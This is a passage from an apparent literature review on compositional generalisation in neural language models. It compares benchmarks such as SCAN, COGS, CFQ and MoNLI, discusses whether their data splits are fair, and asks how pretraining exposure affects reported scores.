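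Splitting by compound divergence is probably the most thorough way to stop a model from relying on familiar combinations, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because one can't tell from a failing score which combinations were the problem. Kim and Linzen complain that such a split may not correspond to any linguistic difference that one can name. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that more varied training structures help models in a way that conflicts with using compound divergence to explain why a split is hard.

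Keysers and colleagues suggest choosing settings on a random split, because a validation set that resembles the test set leaks information about the kind of novelty in the test set. Shwartz and colleagues had instead wanted a validation set with its own words, so that researchers would choose settings that suit new vocabulary.

By CFQ's measures, the disjoint-substitution split is at the opposite extreme from CFQ's own splits. If the atoms are the substituted nouns, almost none occur in both the training and test sets, so the atom divergence is close to 1, whereas CFQ allows at most 0.02. The nouns combine with the rest of the sentence in the same ways in both sets. A model could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

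In the string task, Hupkes and colleagues removed four pairs of neighbouring operations, such as "swap repeat", from the training set but kept each operation common in other combinations. The Transformer scored 92% on the ordinary test set and 72% on inputs with the missing pairs. One explanation they consider is that the models had learned some frequent pairs as single units. That would amount to a table of memorised pairs, which an ordinary test set can't reveal.

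Among the combination tests, *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020) is the most similar to MoNLI. Its sentences begin with one of eight quantifiers. Four, including "some", keep the direction of entailment, and four, including "no", reverse it. The premise and hypothesis differ by one of seven kinds of change, made to either sentence, such as replacing "dogs" with "animals", adding an adjective ("small dogs") or adding a relative clause.

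The eight quantifiers and seven changes give 56 combinations. In the hardest version, the training set contains one quantifier with every change and every quantifier with one change, or 14 combinations in all. The test set contains the other 42. A model might learn from "Several dogs ran" and "Several animals ran" that "several" preserves the direction of entailment, and from examples with another quantifier that "small dogs" is more specific than "dogs". It should then predict that "Several small dogs ran" entails "Several dogs ran", even though a lookup table of the training combinations would have no entry for that case.

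BERT got about 75% of the new combinations right, and two kinds of recurrent network scored close to 50%, which is chance. After Yanaka and colleagues added all seven changes for two more quantifiers, one that keeps the direction and one that reverses it, BERT reached 100%.

That result is better than MoNLI's in one respect, because half of the examples reverse the direction and half don't, so a model that always reverses gets no advantage. But the training and test sets share the same tiny vocabulary, so a model may have memorised that dogs are animals. MoNLI tests new nouns with one familiar operator, whereas Yanaka and colleagues test familiar nouns with new combinations of operator and change. A split that held out both the nouns and the combinations would be a stronger test than either.

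The 100% accuracy was also fragile, since every model did markedly worse when the test sentences began with an extra adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran". Yanaka and colleagues infer that the models relied mostly on the beginnings of the sentences. After training on sentences with up to one embedded clause, BERT scored 75.2% on sentences with two and 55.0% on sentences with three.

In the oddest result, BERT trained only on the most deeply nested sentences scored 100% on new sentences of that depth but about 50% at every shallower depth. Much like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book learner, it could handle complicated sentences but not the simple ones they contain.

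### Exchanging a word for its synonym

Hupkes and colleagues also tested substitutivity, the principle that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole expression unchanged. MoNLI is similar, but it replaces a word with a more general or more specific one.

Hupkes and colleagues invented synonyms for four of the string operations, such as "swap_syn" for "swap". In the easier version, each synonym replaced its partner at random in half of the training examples. In the harder version, the synonyms appeared in 0.1% of the training examples, always as the only operation. The researchers then exchanged the operations and their synonyms in test inputs and counted how often the output stayed the same, whether or not it was correct.

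| | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym used as often as the original | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Synonym seen only in very short inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Harder version, cases with at least one wrong output | 14% | 9% | 34% |

Two correct outputs always match, even if the model learned the two words separately. The last row covers the cases where at least one output is wrong. Those outputs can match only if the model makes the same mistake with both words, which is good evidence that it treats them alike. Even the Transformer did so in only about a third of these cases. A table with a separate entry for each word could explain much of the 90% above the last row, but it could not explain a high figure in the last row itself.

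The same method would help with MoNLI. If a model gets "building" wrong in a sentence, it should probably get a close synonym wrong there too. English has few exact synonyms, which is one reason to run this test on an invented language.

Two further tests by Hupkes and colleagues don't depend on splitting the data by words or combinations. To test localism, they had a model work out the innermost operation first, put its answer back into the input and continue outwards. A model that composes meanings step by step should give the same output this way as when it processes the whole input at once. The three designs gave matching outputs in only 46% to 59% of cases. To test overgeneralisation, they put exceptions into the training data and checked whether the model applied the general rule to them before it memorised the right answers, much as children say "goed" before they settle on "went".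 The scores were between 68% and 88%, which suggests that the models picked up general rules, even if not always the intended ones.

### New words in familiar combinations

All the tests so far put familiar words into new combinations or, in the case of synonyms, new contexts. In *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020) instead put new words into familiar sentence patterns. They point out that English speakers can see the contradiction in "All Jabberwocks flug, but some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what "Jabberwock" or "flug" means. The words "all", "some" and "don't" should contribute the same meaning whatever nouns and verbs surround them.

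Goodwin and colleagues built an artificial language with quantifiers, negation, nouns and verbs. They divided the nouns and verbs into blocks, each with six nouns and six verbs arranged from specific to general. Networks with no pretraining had to identify which of seven logical relations held between two sentences. They were trained on 20 or 185 blocks and tested on 20 blocks of new words, whose vectors were random numbers.

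The four networks scored between 93% and 96% on new sentences with familiar nouns and verbs. The most informative test used pairs like "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug", where exactly one of the two sentences must be true. After training on 20 blocks, the networks recognised this relation in 24%, 56%, 73% and 91% of cases. With 185 blocks, they scored between 74% and 86%. Scores also varied widely between blocks of new words, although the blocks differed only in their words.

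Goodwin and colleagues also reversed the order of the two sentences. After training on 20 blocks, a network that had correctly labelled a pair with this relation in one order labelled it correctly in the other only 57% to 67% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences did not reveal any of these failures. The networks had tied the meaning of "some" and "don't" to particular nouns and verbs, so a test needs new nouns and verbs to block that shortcut.

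This design gets around the exemption that Fodor and Pylyshyn made for vocabulary. Both sentences contain the same noun and verb, so the right answer doesn't depend on what those words mean, as it does in MoNLI. A version of MoNLI with invented nouns could use the adjectives of Yanaka and colleagues. For example, "She does not own a blicket" entails "She does not own a red blicket", whatever a blicket is.

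If only the fine-tuning data count, the disjoint-substitution split resembles Goodwin and colleagues' test, because "pug" and "collie" are new words in a familiar kind of negated sentence. But all of these words had appeared in the main models' earlier training data, and in SNLI they were rarely in the scope of "not". If all the training data count, the split is closer to the hedgehog example, where a familiar word appears in a new setting. The two MoNLI models without any earlier training were in the same position as Goodwin and colleagues' networks, but their task was harder because the answers depended on what the words mean.

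### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Despite early failures on SCAN, COGS and CFQ, specialised methods now get perfect or nearly perfect scores on all three, according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025). The paper adds that these methods need either extra training data made for the purpose or drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks.

*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, a system that scores 99.6% on the whole of SCAN and nearly as well on every split. MIRAGE trains on randomly generated grammars and never on SCAN, but it receives a specification of SCAN's grammar with each task. Its results show that a network can apply rules systematically when it is given them, but Lake and Baroni asked whether a network would find the rules on its own. Transformers trained directly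 on SCAN still fail on longer sequences and new templates.

For COGS, *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports a system that gets 100% on all 18 lexical cases and solves both depth cases, but scores 0% on the remaining case, the phrase attached to a subject. These figures come from a single run and use type exact match, so they aren't quite comparable with older ones. SLOG, the benchmark in the paper's title, adds 17 structural cases to the three in COGS.

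Ordinary language models have shown mixed results after fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared the usual method, which trains a model to imitate correct answers symbol by symbol, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model based on its complete answer.

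| | SCAN, length | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | CFQ, largest divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation | 11.9% | 69.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama, best with rewards | 23.4% | 71.5% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen, imitation | 18.4% | 78.1% | 82.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen, best with rewards | 22.7% | 79.1% | 83.2% | 80.8% |

On CFQ, these models score more than four times as high as the networks of 2019. Their COGS scores are all just below 86%, which is what a model would get by solving the lexical cases and failing the structural ones, and these models may be doing roughly that. The length split in SCAN remains hard for them. Both models are far behind today's best, so the table gives a lower bound on what language models can do.

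Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, use a different method for handling longer inputs. A harness is the software around a language model that controls what text the model receives at each step and runs the code it writes. The harness that did best, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long input outside the model. The model writes a program that cuts the input into pieces, passes each piece to a new language model call, and combines the answers.

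Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks and tested it on tasks from 2 to 64 times as long. On its own, the model improved much more on the short tasks than on the long ones. Inside the harness, its scores on the long tasks rose along with those on the short tasks. What it learned also carried over to new subjects, for example from matching documents by writing style to matching mathematical ones. Testing on new subjects in this way amounts to a domain-disjoint split.

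Their explanation is that every call receives a familiar kind of input, even when the task as a whole is new. The system can therefore pass a length split without the network inside it having to handle unusual length. That result counts in favour of the system's reliability, but it is weak evidence of the network's own systematicity, because an ordinary computer program does much of the composition. This arrangement is close to the one role that Fodor and Pylyshyn left for networks, as machinery for a classical system.

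### Whether the benchmarks agree

These splits don't all rank models in the same order, which suggests that they don't measure a single ability. In Fu and Liu's results with imitation training, Qwen beats Llama on both SCAN splits but loses to it on CFQ. On GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography, the order changes between two splits of the same data. Qwen leads by 23 points when the test has new query templates, but Llama leads by 15 points when the test has longer queries. Keysers and colleagues found a similar reversal in 2019. On the splits with the largest compound divergence, their recurrent network scored 6.1% on SCAN to the Transformer's 1.1%, but 14.9% on CFQ to the Transformer's 17.9%.

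A score on one of these tests therefore predicts scores on the others poorly, and "compositional generalisation" is better understood as several related abilities than as a single quantity. A score of 90% on MoNLI's held-out nouns, for example, is no reason to expect 90% on a new quantifier, a longer sentence or a negation in an unfamiliar place. The table compares what each test holds out.

| Test | Seen in training | New at test | Shortcut it blocks |
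|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random | most commands, and nearly every phrase | whole commands | storing complete commands |
| SCAN, "jump" | "jump" alone; other verbs in all commands | "jump" in longer commands | storing each verb with each modifier |
| SCAN, length | answers of up to 22 actions | answers of 24 to 48 actions | storing whole answers |
| COGS, lexical | a word in one role | the same word in another role | learning each word separately for each role |
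| COGS, structural | shallow nesting; phrases attached to objects | deeper nesting; phrases attached to subjects | rules tied to one depth or position |
| CFQ, largest divergence | all the parts, at nearly the same frequencies | many combinations of the parts | relying on frequent combinations |
| Hupkes and colleagues, synonyms | a synonym in very short inputs | the synonym in place of the original | a separate entry for each word, if wrong outputs are compared |
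| Yanaka and colleagues | each quantifier and each change, in some combinations | the remaining combinations | storing each quantifier with each change |
| Goodwin and colleagues | quantifiers and "not" with many nouns and verbs | invented nouns and verbs | tying "some" or "not" to particular nouns and verbs |
| MoNLI, disjoint substitution | "not" with some pairs of nouns | other nouns in the same kind of sentence | storing each pair of nouns with its label |

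## When the training data do not determine the right answer

In the COGS training set, phrases like "on the table" modify only objects. A network trained on it may fail on "The cake on the table burned" because it doesn't generalise systematically, or because it learned a reasonable rule from the data, that subjects don't take such phrases. Researchers make a split harder by removing evidence from the training set, so this ambiguity is more common in harder splits. Before attributing a failure to the model, they need to know that the remaining data determined the right answer.

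Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed a way to prove that they did.

### A learner that memorises every step

The method treats a task as a tree of small steps. The leaves hold the parts of the input, such as words. Every other node has a function that computes its value from the values of the nodes directly below it, and the value at the top is the answer. A composition tree consists of this tree, the set of values each node can take, and the function at each node above the leaves.

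A training set is fair if a very simple learner can perform the whole task perfectly after training on it. The learner receives the tree and, for every training example, the correct value at every node. For each function, it stores which inputs gave which output. To answer a new example, it looks up each function's output in turn, and it fails if it needs an entry it has not stored. A training set is therefore fair if it includes every possible input to each function at least once.

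Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with eight sentences of logic. Each has the form A ⇒ uB, where A and B are true (T) or false (F). The operator u is either ¬, which reverses the value after it, or ε, which leaves it alone. The arrow means "if ... then" and gives F only for T ⇒ F. Four of the eight sentences make a fair training set:

| Training sentence | Inner step | Outer step |
|---|---|---|
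| T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T = T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F = T |
| F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T = T |

The middle column covers both operators with both values, and the last column covers all four inputs to the arrow. The learner can therefore work out T ⇒ ¬T, which is not in the training data, from ¬T = F in the third row and T ⇒ F = F in the first. The other three test sentences can be worked out the same way.

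Only 4 of the 70 possible sets of four sentences make a fair training set, because each sentence must supply a new input to both steps at once. A random split of the sentences into halves would therefore give a fair training set about 6% of the time. But with thousands of examples and only a few possible values at each node, a random split would nearly always be fair.

Whether the learner is given the values at the inner nodes also matters. A learner given only the final answers to the four training sentences could fit them all with a different rule, that a sentence is false when it starts with T and contains ε, and true otherwise. That rule gets two of the four test sentences wrong. So even a fair choice of sentences can fail to determine the right answer for a learner that isn't given the inner values.

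### A fair test that ordinary networks failed

Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger inference task on the same principle. Its sentences combine the quantifiers "every", "some", "no" and "not every" with optional negation, adjectives and adverbs. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". Different nouns or verbs are always unrelated in meaning, so the task doesn't require knowing that dogs are animals. The hard part is working out how the quantifiers and negations interact. There are more than 10²⁶ possible pairs of sentences, and a theorem-proving program supplied the labels.

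The hardest version used the least varied training set that was still fair. Geiger and colleagues drew 500,000 training examples from this set and checked that the memorising learner solved the task perfectly. They also trained the networks to predict the relation between smaller parts of the two sentences, such as "tall kid" and "tall kid", because the memorising learner had that information.

| Model | How it combines the words | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
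|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | averages the word vectors of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| LSTM encoder | reads each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| TreeNN | builds up each sentence along its own tree | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| Attention LSTM | reads word by word and compares words across sentences | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | builds up both sentences together in one tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | the same, with a more complex combining function | 99.9% | 90.3% |

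The first four scores are even worse than they look. In this language, the two sentences together always contain an odd number of negative words if they contradict each other, and an even number if one entails the other. The three labels are equally common, so a rule that answered "contradiction" for every odd count and "entailment" for every even count would score 67%.

Because the training set was fair, missing evidence can't explain the failures. Geiger and colleagues attribute them to the architecture. The first three models encode each sentence as a single vector before comparing the two, but the task requires comparing the sentences part by part. The fourth can compare words but can't repeat the comparison at each level of a tree. Doubling the size of the vectors made almost no difference. The two successful models had the right tree built in, so their scores don't show that a network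 can find the tree by itself. When the researchers withheld the labels for the smaller parts, the hardest version of the task was no longer fair by their own definition, and every model failed it.

They also found that some earlier tests were unfair in this sense. One left out of its training data every example of how a particular pair of quantifiers acts on a particular relation between words. The memorising learner would have no entry for that step, so failing the test was no evidence against a network.

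### Whether the disjoint-substitution split is fair

The procedure for solving MoNLI also makes a small composition tree, with one function for the relation between the nouns, one for the presence of "not" and one that combines the two results. The split distributes the necessary evidence over different rounds of training:

| Step | What the learner must have seen | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
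| relation between the nouns | each test pair, such as "dog" and "pug" | pretraining and SNLI |
| check for "not" | sentences with and without it | fine-tuning data and SNLI |
| combination, with "not" | both directions of entailment | fine-tuning data |
| combination, without "not" | both directions of entailment | SNLI |

The combining step takes only a relation and whether "not" is present, so it doesn't matter which nouns produced the relation. In principle, the memorising learner needs two negated examples to complete the third row, and the fine-tuning set has 1,002. The fine-tuning data don't help at all with the first row.

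The models may therefore have been trained on evidence for every step, but never on "not" with these particular nouns. This is why the MoNLI paper calls the test "hard" but "fair". For the first row, Geiger and colleagues rely on the models' high scores on plain sentences.

That is reasonable for BERT, which got 94.4% of the plain sentences right, but less so for CBOW, which got 64.6%. Both figures are averages over all the plain sentences, while whether the test is fair depends on the particular pairs in the test set. One could check this directly by deleting "not" from the 200 test examples, swapping the labels and testing each model on them before fine-tuning. If a model gets a pair wrong, it may not know the relation between those nouns. Even for BERT, the test is fair only in a looser sense than the 2019 definition, because the fine-tuning examples give the final label and not the relation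 between the nouns.

The test was unfair to the two models with no pretraining. They had no source for the first row of the table, so their failure doesn't show that the architectures can't learn to reverse a relation. Fairness matters less for the six models that passed, because missing evidence can't explain their success.

### Two COGS tasks that look alike

Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) apply the idea of fairness to COGS in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*. They compare a task that is easy for networks with one on which networks trained from scratch score about zero.

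In the easy task, the name "Paula" appears in training only on its own, paired with its formula. Other names appear in training as both subjects and objects, and "Paula" appears in both roles at test. A network only has to infer that "Paula" belongs with the other names, and the format of its formula is a strong clue. For the hard task, the one with "The cake on the table burned", Jabbar and colleagues argue that the training data leave the intended rule ambiguous or even count against it.

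Real languages have gaps of this kind. English speakers say "the cat is sleepy", "the sleepy cat" and "the cat is asleep", but they don't say "the asleep cat". A learner who assumed that every adjective can go in both places would get "asleep" wrong.

To find out what the easy task depends on, Jabbar and colleagues removed its clues one at a time, using the revised formulas of ReCOGS. When they gave "Paula" a formula shaped like a verb's, accuracy on "Paula" fell from 92% to 3% as a subject and from 81% to 19% as an object. When they restored the formula but removed every name from subject position in training, the easy task became much like the hard one, and accuracy was 22% as a subject and 40% as an object.

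They also made the hard task easier by adding training sentences whose subjects contain phrases beginning with "beside", while "in" and "on" still appeared only after objects. Accuracy rose from 4% to 87%. Moisio and colleagues object that this only creates a different task, in which the network has to treat "in" and "on" like "beside". Making a task easier with a hint doesn't prove that the original task was ill-posed, but the experiment does show that the network could produce the right formulas once it had evidence that subjects can take such phrases.

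### Pretraining as a source of the missing evidence

Ordinary English text contains many subjects with prepositional phrases but none of the formulas that COGS requires as output. Jabbar and colleagues therefore argue that pretraining can resolve the ambiguity without revealing the answers. They fine-tuned T5-base, a pretrained model with 220 million parameters, which scored 76% on the hard task in ReCOGS. The paper that introduced T5 appeared a year before COGS, so the model's pretraining data are very unlikely to have included the formulas.

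But pretraining wasn't enough by itself. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, list earlier results in which T5 scored 0% on the same task in the original COGS format. Put together, the results look like this:

| | Original COGS | ReCOGS |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 0% | 1% |
| Pretrained T5 | 0% | 76% |

The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that T5 needed both its knowledge of English and the changes in ReCOGS. One of those changes puts some objects at the start of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent". The training set therefore has phrases like "in the tent" near the start of a sentence, though still not inside a subject.

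Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of COGS's notation. Deleting the "x _" from variables such as "x _ 3" raised a Transformer's accuracy on new names as objects from 62% to 81%.

The tests of deeper nesting had a worse problem. COGS numbers its variables by the position of the word, so longer test sentences need numbers that never occurred in training. If the highest training number were 47, a network would have only a random vector for 48. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered them, without adding deeper nesting. The networks then did far better than the best published results on the nesting tasks, so their earlier failures had mostly shown that they couldn't use symbols they had never seen.

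### Adding variety without giving away the answer

The SCAN test in which networks are trained on "jump" only as a one-word command may also be unfair. Suppose "twice" is a function that takes an action and returns it repeated. The memorising learner can store the result of applying this function to WALK, but it has no entry for JUMP. With this tree, the test is unfair no matter how many other verbs appear with "twice".

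In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" to the original training set, which has only three verbs in longer commands. They removed old examples so that the set didn't grow, and "jump" still appeared only once, by itself. As the number of verbs increased, both Transformers and recurrent networks improved until they were nearly perfect. A Transformer did well with as few as 2,000 training examples, less than a fifth of the original number.

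The new verbs had to appear in several commands each, as the networks still struggled when most of them appeared in only one or a few. With more verbs, the vector for "jump" also moved closer to the other verbs' vectors, which fits the idea that the network had begun to treat them as one category.

In another experiment, Patel and colleagues separated learning the rules from learning the word. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then trained it further on the original SCAN data. It did very poorly on "jump" when all its parameters could change, but was nearly perfect when only the word vectors and the output layer could. The Transformer had already learned rules that would work for a new verb, and training all its parameters on the narrower data damaged them.

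Fairness also depends on how one draws the tree. If "twice" instead returned an empty pattern, "do it, do it again", with the action filled in at a later step, the original SCAN data might be fair. But a network would have to discover this pattern itself, and three verbs are weak evidence for it. The formal definition assumes that the learner already knows the tree, so a training set can be fair and still give a network little help in finding the tree.

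Moisio and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the definition demands too much. Geiger and colleagues present full coverage of every function as sufficient for fairness, but also call it a minimal requirement. If full coverage were necessary, it would be unfair to expect a model to handle a familiar structure in a new place, though people regularly understand sentences whose exact structure they have never met.

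Moisio and colleagues tested their view on the hard COGS task. They never put a prepositional phrase in a training subject. Instead they added other ways of building noun phrases, one after another:

| Added to the training set so far | Accuracy on subjects with prepositional phrases |
|---|---|
| nothing new, but more sentences | 1.7% |
| phrases like "eating a bone" after subjects | 6.2% |
| the same kind of phrase after objects | 16.8% |
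| adjectives | 26.0% |
| relative clauses, such as "that walked" | 55.4% |
| plurals | 69.3% |
| other verb tenses | 73.3% |
| two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row has as many words as the largest of these training sets, so size doesn't explain the rise. The tenses are a useful control because they add no variety to noun phrases. The small gain from them is well within the variation between runs, which was up to 18 points in the middle rows.

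Wu and colleagues had also added phrases like "eating a bone", and thought these helped because they use the variable numbers that subjects need. If so, adding the phrases to subjects alone should have worked equally well. But in a replication by Moisio and colleagues, accuracy was 32.0% with the phrases in both positions and 0.2% with them only in subjects.

A network can therefore learn the intended rule from data that don't strictly determine it. Jabbar and colleagues could fairly reply that the added phrases are also evidence for the rule, because if adjectives and relative clauses occur with both subjects and objects, prepositional phrases probably do too. Both groups have shown that the result depends heavily on the training data, so a score of zero on the original COGS task is poor evidence that Transformers are generally unable to learn the rule.

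### What people do with ambiguous examples

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, argue that ambiguous training data do not make a test unfair. They think such tests are meant to reveal a learner's prior leanings through the rule it chooses when several fit the data. The question is then whether people lean towards the rule scored as correct in COGS.

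In one experiment, English-speaking adults learned an invented language of eight words from short videos of shapes hitting each other. The verb came first, and an adjective followed its noun. In the 20 training examples, the adjective for "blue" described only grammatical objects. The participants then had to describe scenes with a blue subject.

Of 68 participants, 26 had learned the language well enough to reproduce all the repeated training examples. These 26 put the adjective on the subject, as the scene required, in 88% of their answers. They may have been following English, in which an adjective like "blue" can describe either a subject or an object. The second experiment therefore used an adjective meaning that a shape had cracked as a result of the collision. In English sentences of this kind, a result adjective can describe the object, as in "the man wiped the table clean", but not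 the subject, so "the man wiped the table exhausted" can't mean that the wiping exhausted him. The 55 successful learners still extended the adjective to subjects in 68% of their answers, and only seven never did so.

Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults already know a language, so they are a poor comparison for a network trained from scratch. They also doubt that the second experiment rules out the influence of English, since participants may have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle". Both objections are reasonable. More than half of the participants in each experiment also failed to learn the language, and the study used adjectives because prepositional phrases had proved too hard in a pilot. The study is good evidence that many adults extend a modifier to a new position, but not that a learner without prior knowledge should.

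A little probability shows how strong a leaning this can require. Suppose that under the free rule, where phrases may follow any noun, a share s of them would follow subjects. Under the restricted rule, all of them follow objects. After n phrases, all on objects, the odds are

P(free | data) / P(restricted | data) = P(free) / P(restricted) × (1 − s)ⁿ.

If s is one fifth and n is 50, the last factor is about 1 in 70,000, so a learner would have to favour the free rule by more than 70,000 to 1 beforehand to still prefer it. This assumes the learner treats the examples as a representative sample. A participant who thinks the experimenter has not yet shown every kind of sentence has no reason to count the missing kinds as evidence against the free rule.

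People don't always generalise freely. *Conservativity in the Scope of Phonological Generalization Learning* found that learners were cautious about extending new sound patterns to unfamiliar word forms, according to a summary by HKU Linguistics. "Human-like" generalisation therefore can't mean always choosing the broadest rule, so researchers have to measure what people do with each kind of pattern.

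Linguists have long made a similar argument about how children learn language, called the "poverty of the stimulus". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets it out formally: several rules fit the sentences that children hear, yet children reliably settle on the right one, so they must have leanings that favour it. For example, children learn to ask "Will the man who did read the book leave?", moving "will" to the front rather than the first auxiliary verb, "did". By one estimate, fewer than one in a thousand sentences addressed to children show which rule is right.

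Yang and colleagues trained networks on amounts of text similar to what children hear. With 10 million words, the networks already did better than chance on such patterns, but they improved less efficiently than children do as the amount of text grew. Adding inductive biases inspired by human cognition improved the networks' grammar in general, but did not consistently help with these patterns. The right biases are evidently hard to specify in advance, and researchers usually pretrain on more text instead.

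## When pretraining has already shown the model the test words

The MoNLI split is disjoint only within the fine-tuning data, and words such as "dog" and "pug" had already appeared in BERT's pretraining data. Whether this invalidates the test depends on what BERT learned about those words during pretraining.

### Knowing a word and having seen the answer

MoNLI requires some earlier exposure to the test words, since a model must already have learned that pugs are dogs. But pretraining might also have included the held-out contexts. For example, "He doesn't own a dog, let alone a pug" puts both words under a negation in the order used in the test. After enough sentences like this, a model could have learned the reversed relation separately for each pair. This is unlikely to have helped BERT much, since it got only 2.2% of the negated examples right before fine-tuning. If its pretraining text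 did contain the answers, BERT could not use them for this task.

COGS is more vulnerable. It restricts the contexts in which certain words, called context-controlled words, appear during training. "Hedgehog", for example, is a subject in training and an object at test. But T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from C4, a collection of web pages that surely includes sentences with "hedgehog" as an object.

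*Uncontrolled lexical exposure leads to overestimation of compositional generalization in pretrained models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) argues that a test of systematicity has to withhold all direct evidence about the uses of a word that it tests. T5 may still have to learn how to translate COGS's sentences, because C4 doesn't contain the formulas, but the paper argues that this tests a different ability, which is adapting to a new task when the fine-tuning data leave out some uses of a word.

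They compare the problem to a 1958 experiment in which Jean Berko asked children for the plural of "wug". She used an invented word because a child who says "slugs" may only be repeating a word they have heard.

Pretraining also exposes a model to how often each word occurs. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models tend to rely on word frequency when they judge entailment, and that fine-tuning on inference data makes them rely on it more. "Dog" is much more common than "pug", so a word scorer could use frequency as a rough measure of generality. Holding out different nouns would not prevent this, because pretraining would have supplied the frequencies of those nouns too.

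### Replacing "hedgehog" with an invented word

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky replaced the context-controlled words in COGS, both in the sentences and in the formulas. "Emma liked the hedgehog" might become "Emma liked the bahufowu". They used two kinds of replacement:

- **Invented strings.** They drew letters at random, either freely ("dvalcxw") or with alternating consonants and vowels ("bahufowu"), and made a shorter and a longer set of each. They searched C4 to check that none of the strings occurred there. T5 splits such a string into smaller pieces, for which it already has vectors.
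- **New embeddings.** They added 21 new entries to T5's vocabulary, each with its own vector. This guarantees that T5 has never met the word, and no search is necessary. The vectors started as random numbers, as the average of the existing vectors plus some noise, or as spare vectors that T5 had never used.

They fine-tuned T5-base five times for each version, each time long enough for it to learn the training examples with the replaced words perfectly. They also made a test set of 12,000 sentences in which each word keeps the role it had in training. If a training sentence was "The bahufowu ate the cake", this set might include "The bahufowu ate the donut".

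| Word used | All new cases | Lexical cases only | Extra set, familiar role |
|---|---|---|---|
| real word | 83.3% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| invented string (four sets) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| new embedding, random | 32.3% | 36.8% | 79.3% |
| new embedding, average | 6.0% | 7.0% | 37.9% |
| new embedding, spare | 5.9% | 6.8% | 40.4% |

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky conclude that earlier work overestimated T5's ability to generalise, by 14 to 19 points when measured with the strings and by about 51 points with the best of the new embeddings.

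The extra test set undermines this reading for the strings. If T5 had owed its original score to having seen "hedgehog" as an object, removing that experience should have lowered its score mainly when the word took a new role. But T5 lost 19 to 27 points on the extra set, where the invented word kept its familiar role. In all four sets of strings, it scored slightly higher on the lexical cases, where the role was new.

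A simpler explanation is that T5 had trouble with the strings themselves. It has to reproduce "bahufowu" piece by piece, and a single wrong piece makes the whole formula wrong. If so, the original 83% overstates how well T5 handles unfamiliar words, but the drop is not evidence that it fails to combine words with new roles.

With new embeddings, the extra set supports the opposite conclusion. T5 with randomly initialised vectors scored 79.3% in familiar roles and 36.8% in new ones, a further loss of more than 40 points. It could produce the new words, since about 97% of its answers to the lexical cases contained at least one of them, but it put them into wrong formulas.

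### More pretraining, worse results

To find out whether pretraining caused this, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky pretrained copies of a smaller version of T5 on different amounts of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned each with new, randomly initialised embeddings. They compared these with a copy that had no pretraining and with the released T5-small, which was trained on C4.

| Tokens in pretraining | All new cases | Lexical cases only | Extra set, familiar role |
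|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.9% | 87.4% | 90.2% |
| 1 million | 67.8% | 79.1% | 83.4% |
| 5 million | 60.2% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 25 million | 53.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| 50 million | 51.6% | 60.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 million | 78.7% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 billion | 72.2% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| 1 trillion (released T5) | 27.9% | 32.6% | 80.2% |

They describe this as a case of inverse scaling, where more training makes a model worse. The evidence for a general trend is weak. The correlation between the amount of pretraining and accuracy was −0.29 (p = 0.07), and the copy with 100 million tokens did best. The difference between familiar and new roles is 48 points in the last row and at most about 8 in any other. The last row also differs from the rest in the source of its text.

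The comparison between the first and last rows is much more solid, and it makes it hard to believe that the 51-point figure measures overestimation. A network with no pretraining can't have benefited from earlier exposure, yet it scored 75% where the released T5 scored 28%. New embeddings must therefore do more than remove T5's earlier experience of a word. They probably also put T5 at a disadvantage, because a network that has adapted to one set of vectors over a trillion tokens may handle a very different vector badly. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky treat the result as a lower bound on T5's ability.

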